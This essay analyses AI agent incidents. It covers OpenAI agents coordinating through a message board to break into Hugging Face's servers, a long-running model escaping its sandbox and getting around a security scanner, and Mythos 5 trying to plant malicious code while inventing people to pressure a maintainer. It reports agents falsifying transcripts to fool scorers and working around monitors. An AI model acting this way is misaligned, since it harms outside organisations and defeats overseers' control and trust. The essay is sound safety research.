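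Whether a failure can be undone often depends more on the setting than on the model. A deleted folder, for example, can be restored if there is a backup. Even if a company doesn't know what would trigger the model's harmful tendency, it can keep backups, delay large payments and require a person to approve dangerous commands. These precautions do much less against a jailbreak that extracts dangerous information, because the attacker keeps the answer. A user who received the same information by accident would usually have no use for it.

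## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

An agent partly makes its own inputs, because each action it takes affects what it reads next, but forecasts of rare failures treat inputs as something that users send. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were trying to pass a test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and no attacker had planted instructions.

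OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The same day, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

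### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each task specifies one vulnerability in a target program, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed only that vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. But the benchmark's developers estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

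On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other agents in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it turned off many of the protections in its products. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it said both models also had reduced refusals for hacking. Wijk and colleagues add that neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to help without refusing.

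| Safeguard | During the test |
|---|---|
| No direct internet access | On, but agents got around it |
| Separation between agents | Intended, but agents shared a service through which they could communicate |
| Security monitoring | On, but an early alert did not stop the test |
| Filters against dangerous hacking | Off |
| System prompt used in products | Absent |
| Second model that reviews risky actions | Absent |
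| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests |

The weak point was a service with internet access that let agents install software. Many agents used the same copy. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. On June 27 a security tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board but decided the test could continue. Heavy use crashed the service on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. By July 8, a day after testing resumed, agents had found another way to leave messages.

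### From a request for help to an attack

An agent started the main message board after concluding that its task was impossible. It noticed traces of other agents in the shared service and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using that check, but the agents spent the following days trying to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores.

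Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs or information about the scorer. On July 10, one found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours.

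That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The most important coordinating agents all stopped early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something external ended their runs, but could not determine what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. On July 19, a security alert drew OpenAI's attention to suspicious activity in its systems. Within hours, before OpenAI began stopping the tests, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day, OpenAI connected the suspicious activity to the Hugging Face attack.

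### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, according to its timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

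| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure of general use | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly seeking the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate because an agent might read old records to learn about the scorer. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and the list of motives did not include harming Hugging Face.

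Agents often recognized that they were going beyond what their task allowed. Wijk and colleagues checked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts and give no overall rate, but they found no agent that thought the attack was a legitimate part of its task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part, though some may have participated only briefly.

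A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another realized it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

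The agent that vetoed the email appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the way to extract internal files. If so, its safety behavior was very narrow, because it objected to an email but not to breaking into a company's servers. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### Six days at OpenAI

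The investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits, which was too little time to read all the transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

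The transcripts were not completely reliable, because agents had learned to make them show false results. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. More skillful tampering would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI also limited what the investigation could cover. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions left out how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

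OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their judgment calls reflected a wish not to discourage companies from allowing such investigations. The basic sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators reconstructed it from different records, but the figures on motives are much less certain.

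### Search without an attacker

The agents chose what to try, saw the results and reused what worked, as an attacker does, but with no wish to cause harm.

The agents could easily try a great many actions. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600, and Fortune (2026) reported that most failed but together gradually gave the agents a way in. The agents usually got clear feedback on each step, because a login either worked or did not.

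The agents got much poorer feedback on their final goal, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Some agents therefore left behind scripts to post what the scorer did next to the board. An agent that did this gained nothing itself and risked failing its task. Other agents persuaded one that still had a very large budget to end its run early for such an experiment. Although the agents' shared search was good at finding ways into computers, it never revealed that the transcript check didn't exist and that they had no need to break in.

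Sharing made the largest difference. At least three agents seem to have learned to falsify their transcripts before the method became popular, but their versions didn't spread. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility is that nobody had packaged them for others to use. After another agent posted ready-to-use code, at least 30 agents had altered their transcripts by the end of that day. The bank card fraud and the ring attack on KataGo also became more dangerous once people could copy them instead of rediscovering them.

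Sharing changes the arithmetic of rare failures too. Suppose *N* agents each have a chance *q* of finding a way to attack an outside system. If they work separately, the expected number of attackers is *Nq*. If the first to succeed posts the method and *M* agents then join, it is approximately

[1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ] · *M*

Take 20,000 agents, and let *M* be 700, as in the actual attack. The other numbers are made up.

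| Chance *q* per agent | Expected attackers, working separately | Expected attackers, with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 127 |

Making each agent 100 times less likely to find a way in reduces the expected number of attackers 100-fold if agents work separately, but only about 5.5-fold if they share what they find. To reduce it further, a developer would also have to make agents less willing to join. If *M* fell from 700 to 7, the expected number of attackers with both changes would be 1.3, even with sharing.

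The agents were searching for weaknesses in computer systems, while a jailbreaker searches for weaknesses in a model's refusals. But the agents' search also led them into situations where they stopped restraining themselves, with stolen credentials available and hundreds of other agents already taking part. Unlike KataGo, which needed an opponent to steer it into trouble, these agents got there through their own search, and the messages they left brought other agents into the same situation.

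One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This pressure came from other agents that were supposed to be unreachable, not from the task or OpenAI's instructions, so a developer who had tested each agent alone would have missed it.

### Hacking tests or blocked tasks

The harmful tendency may have been tied to hacking tests, or it may appear whenever an agent is stuck on a task. If it's the latter, the attack is a warning about ordinary use.

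There is a good case for the first reading. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that would have flagged their work. It gave some of them far more time to reason than its customers can buy. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It later built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and software from its products could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that the second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

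These results suggest that the same models would be much safer in OpenAI's products. They don't isolate the effect of the hacking task, because OpenAI used ExploitGym in both cases. The filters against dangerous hacking are also a poor test of whether an agent respects its limits, since they would have flagged the legitimate ExploitGym work too. An agent that caused unauthorized harm without hacking might not trigger them.

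The strongest evidence that the trigger was narrow comes from the tasks themselves. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to take part. This suggests that the trigger was being stuck for a long time, which is narrow but could be common outside hacking tests, because people give agents impossible tasks whenever they send a broken link, leave out a file or forget to grant a permission.

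OpenAI found similar behavior in training on tasks unrelated to hacking. The agent that left the note in May needed a protein database file. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time on a test site that offered no way to set one. It found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. A third had to recreate a piece of software by studying how the software responded to inputs, but the agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Training rewarded the last two solutions. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

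The account of models as bundles of habits would predict this. Training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and they did it more often when they met obstacles. In ExploitGym they had the skills and encouragement to do it by hacking, which probably made the consequences much worse than in an office task.

The combination of three factors that OpenAI describes as rare seems less rare, partly because the factors were not independent. OpenAI had trained the persistence into the model, more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and the agents produced the messages themselves. The agents had already built a message board and gained administrator access to the software service in June. After OpenAI closed those routes, they found new ones within about a day of restarting. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in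 the service and used them to regain administrator access. The tendency was therefore not confined to the main model, although OpenAI was also evaluating the other model at the time.

Agents like these keep looking for ways forward until they reach a dangerous context, so the rarity of such contexts offers little protection. This doesn't imply that ordinary users' agents will often attack outside companies. OpenAI's examples from training show that agents sometimes broke rules on everyday tasks, but a few examples and a rising trend aren't enough to estimate how often its products do so.

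Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by giving the same model hacking tasks and office tasks, making half of each kind impossible, and counting how often agents exceeded their permissions. They would see little of this in the office tasks if the tendency were tied to hacking tests, but would see it in the impossible tasks of both kinds if it were tied to being stuck. Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's usual product safeguards, and with messages from other agents, would show how much each affects the behavior.

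According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, search training data for similar cases, and retrain models without parts of that data to find where such behavior comes from. Only OpenAI can currently do this for the main model. But outside researchers could run the office half of the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and is publicly available.

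## Agents on long tasks in unfamiliar settings

Most agents do ordinary work, such as fixing software or compiling reports, without being asked to hack anything. This work can still lead a model into a context that triggers a harmful tendency, and a long task gives it more chances to do so. If each step has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting such a context, a 1,000-step task has about a 1% chance of meeting at least one. Running 100,000 of these tasks would produce about 1,000 encounters, compared with about one from 100,000 one-step conversations. But the tasks contain 100 million steps in total, and 100 million one-step conversations would also produce about 1,000 encounters. Under these assumptions, a long task is riskier than a short one only because it has more steps.

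In practice the steps aren't independent, because each one starts from the results of earlier ones. The next step is usually familiar as long as the work goes well. If a login fails or a file is missing, the agent tries something less usual, then something stranger if that fails too. Obstacles therefore lead agents toward situations that developers are unlikely to have tested.

Suppose 5% of the 1,000-step tasks get stuck halfway, and the chance of meeting a trigger rises to 1 in 1,000 per step for the last 500 steps of those tasks. About 2,000 of the 5,000 stuck tasks then meet a trigger, compared with about 950 of the other 95,000. Tests on 100-step tasks would end before the point where tasks get stuck, so a developer who ran only those tests would forecast about a third of the true total.

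### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026, OpenAI began limited internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was already known for disproving Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the usual tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

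Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then found one and published the result.

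A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded only failed attempts. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission too early to show what they would do if they found a way out of their limits. The task also had nothing to do with hacking. The trigger seems to have been a conflict between two sets of instructions, which is common in office work. This suggests that agents can break out of their limits outside hacking tests, although a single case doesn't show how often it happens.

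The harm was small, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around the scanner. It was honest with the user about what it was doing, even though it failed to show restraint. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so a control that approves or blocks single actions may miss the outcome they lead to.

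Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours, a short time for testing long tasks on networked computers, before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The most concerning behavior emerged only afterwards, in monitored use.

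OpenAI made four changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models forgot them more often as tasks grew longer. It added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck. By July 20, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

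Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model but objected that the changes mostly catch attempts without removing the tendency behind them. He also doubts that forgotten instructions were the real problem. The scanner case supports his doubt, because the model's output explicitly described getting around a control. Better memory may still help with an instruction like the one about Slack. Monitoring helps only where someone has turned it on, and that same month OpenAI wasn't monitoring the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

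### Nineteen actions outside a test

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected, or could have affected, real people and organizations. Most came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

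| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that it wrongly connected with the exercise. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

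The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. Neither the steps in a run nor the runs were independent, so 19 actions in 122 runs don't give a probability per step.

Obstacles were again part of the cause. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs the agent broke the limits even though it had the instructions it needed, so being stuck can't fully explain the behavior. The prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but it didn't specify what they were allowed to use the internet for.

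Mythos 5 showed restraint early in the most serious run. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes it ruling out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later in the run, it concluded that the consequences of its attack were real and carried on. Evaluators who ended the test early would have judged the agent safe.

### Judgment that changes during the task

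A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and continues from it. This means the model writes part of its own context. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to study the attack. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether attacking would be harmful.

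After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Having information about the harm did not stop the model, but a direct prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. This gives some support to OpenAI's attempt to make models remember instructions. The other three runs support Mowshowitz, because the model attacked with the prohibition in its context.

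Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The models that refused requests in chat and then carried them out with tools had a similar weakness.

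A warning works much better before an attack starts than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports on experiments in which Anthropic replayed the same incident. Putting a warning in the model's notes beforehand cut the chance of an attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model took its own progress notes to mean that its approach was already approved.

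Models vary in how likely they are to start the attack. Three other models began it in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Anthropic had found a related effect in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 systems installed it. Researchers showed each tool result from that run, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real than the copy that did the task. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often after hours of work toward a goal.

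### Newer models and routine work

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

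Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and tested them on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by leaving the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

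These rates apply to agents that are already blocked, so the total number of violations also depends on how often agents are blocked. If that happened in 1 in 100 tasks, 100,000 tasks would lead to about 390 violations by Mythos 5 and 31 by Mythos 5.2.

The improvement is large, but some of it may be specific to tests. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected it was being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same trend among the models they tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked less. If a model holds back because a situation looks like a test, its restraint is itself a narrow safety behavior.

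The available figures for routine work are lower. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts among tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests by staff, and the monitor raised none at the highest level. OpenAI published that count in March, before it reported the problems with its long-running model, and it couldn't measure how many cases the monitor had missed.

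Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion is one response, a long task contains many of them. A rate of exactly 0.01%, spread evenly, would affect nearly one in ten tasks with 1,000 responses. Far fewer tasks would be affected if the unwanted actions came in clusters, as the ones UK AISI found did. We therefore can't work out how many users are affected from the rate per response alone.

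Anthropic thinks behavior as serious as the attacks is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack. Its scan of about 481 million transcripts found four such incidents, all in hacking tests. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own systems, but most of the transcripts came from testing and training, so the scan doesn't measure what happens on customers' computers.

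### Whether harm or restraint carries over further

An unfamiliar setting can suppress a model's harmful habits as easily as its safe ones. For example, a model that misbehaves only when asked for a Python string would not misbehave while booking a flight. More novelty leads to more harm only if harmful tendencies carry over to new settings better than restraint does.

Let *h* be the chance that an agent's work on a task leads it toward a harmful action, and *s* the chance that a safety behavior then stops it:

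chance of harm = *h* · (1 − *s*)

Weakening a harmful tendency and a nearly reliable safety behavior by the same proportion makes an agent much more dangerous. If *h* is 2% and *s* is 99% in a familiar setting, the chance of harm is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If an unfamiliar setting halves both, to 1% and 49.5%, the chance of harm rises to about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, because the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 1% to about 50%. The harmful tendency would have to become about 50 times weaker to cancel this out.

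Whether harmful behavior or restraint carries over further depends on where the harm comes from. Harm that comes from accidental associations, like the cues behind conditional misalignment, probably carries over poorly to settings without the cue. But in the cases from OpenAI and UK AISI, the agents did harm in order to finish their tasks. Developers reward finishing tasks in nearly every kind of training, so the drive to finish should appear almost anywhere. To hold back, an agent has to overcome that drive in settings where developers may never have rewarded restraint. In Mythos 5, the drive clearly carried over further than restraint did.

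There is also evidence that restraint can generalize beyond training. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training didn't include. Restraint can also depend on different facts in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognized as real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

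*ScopeBench* (2026) has 30 tasks that agents can't complete without crossing a boundary. Each task comes in versions with and without a statement that forbids crossing it. Comparing the versions would show how well agents respect a stated limit when doing so means failing the task.

### Does an agent search against its own values?

Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argued in 2022 that an agent's values don't have to hold up in every possible context. Suppose an agent cares about people but would stop caring in some strange situation. It has no reason to look for that situation, and if it can foresee that a plan would lead there, its present concern for people gives it a reason to reject the plan. Similarly, someone who has given up drinking can stay sober by avoiding the temptations they couldn't resist.

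Turner contrasted this with an agent that wants a high rating from an evaluator. Such an agent benefits from any mistake the evaluator makes in its favor, so its planning becomes a search for those mistakes, and the evaluator would have to withstand everything the agent could think of. An agent that cares about the work itself doesn't have this reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

The argument covers only the agent's own search. Other people can still look for inputs that defeat its values, as they do in jailbreaks and prompt injection. An agent can also end up in a bad situation without looking for it, just as the former drinker might walk into a bar to use the phone. Turner's agent avoids only the dangers it foresees. Mythos 5 ruled out real-world harm early in its run, but it still got into later situations in which it went ahead.

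An agent could protect its values while they are active, for instance by writing a firm rule into its notes. The experiment with the explicit prohibition suggests this could work most of the time. In the actual run, the notes preserved the plan of attack instead.

A context-bound value may be inactive when the agent makes its plan, which is a harder problem for Turner's argument. In the attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A concern that doesn't come up during planning can't count against the plan, even if the model would express it when asked.

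An agent may also reason its way out of its restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all 15 favored the view that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, the model was in effect searching for a description of its situation under which its restraint would not apply, which is close to the search Turner thought an agent would have no reason to make. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on what models write about their own reasoning.

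Whether Turner's premise fits agents rewarded for a score depends on the goals they learn in training. An agent rewarded for passing software tests might learn to aim for working code or just for passing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be aiming for the score, since nearly all of those sampled were trying to reach the scorer or learn about it. The case of OpenAI's long-running model is less clear. It published its result where the benchmark specified, and OpenAI doesn't mention any score that depended on this.

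Researchers could tell the two apart by giving an agent a task with a faulty scorer that accepts a wrong answer and letting the agent discover the fault. An agent that cares about the work would do it properly or report the fault, while one that cares about the score would submit the wrong answer.
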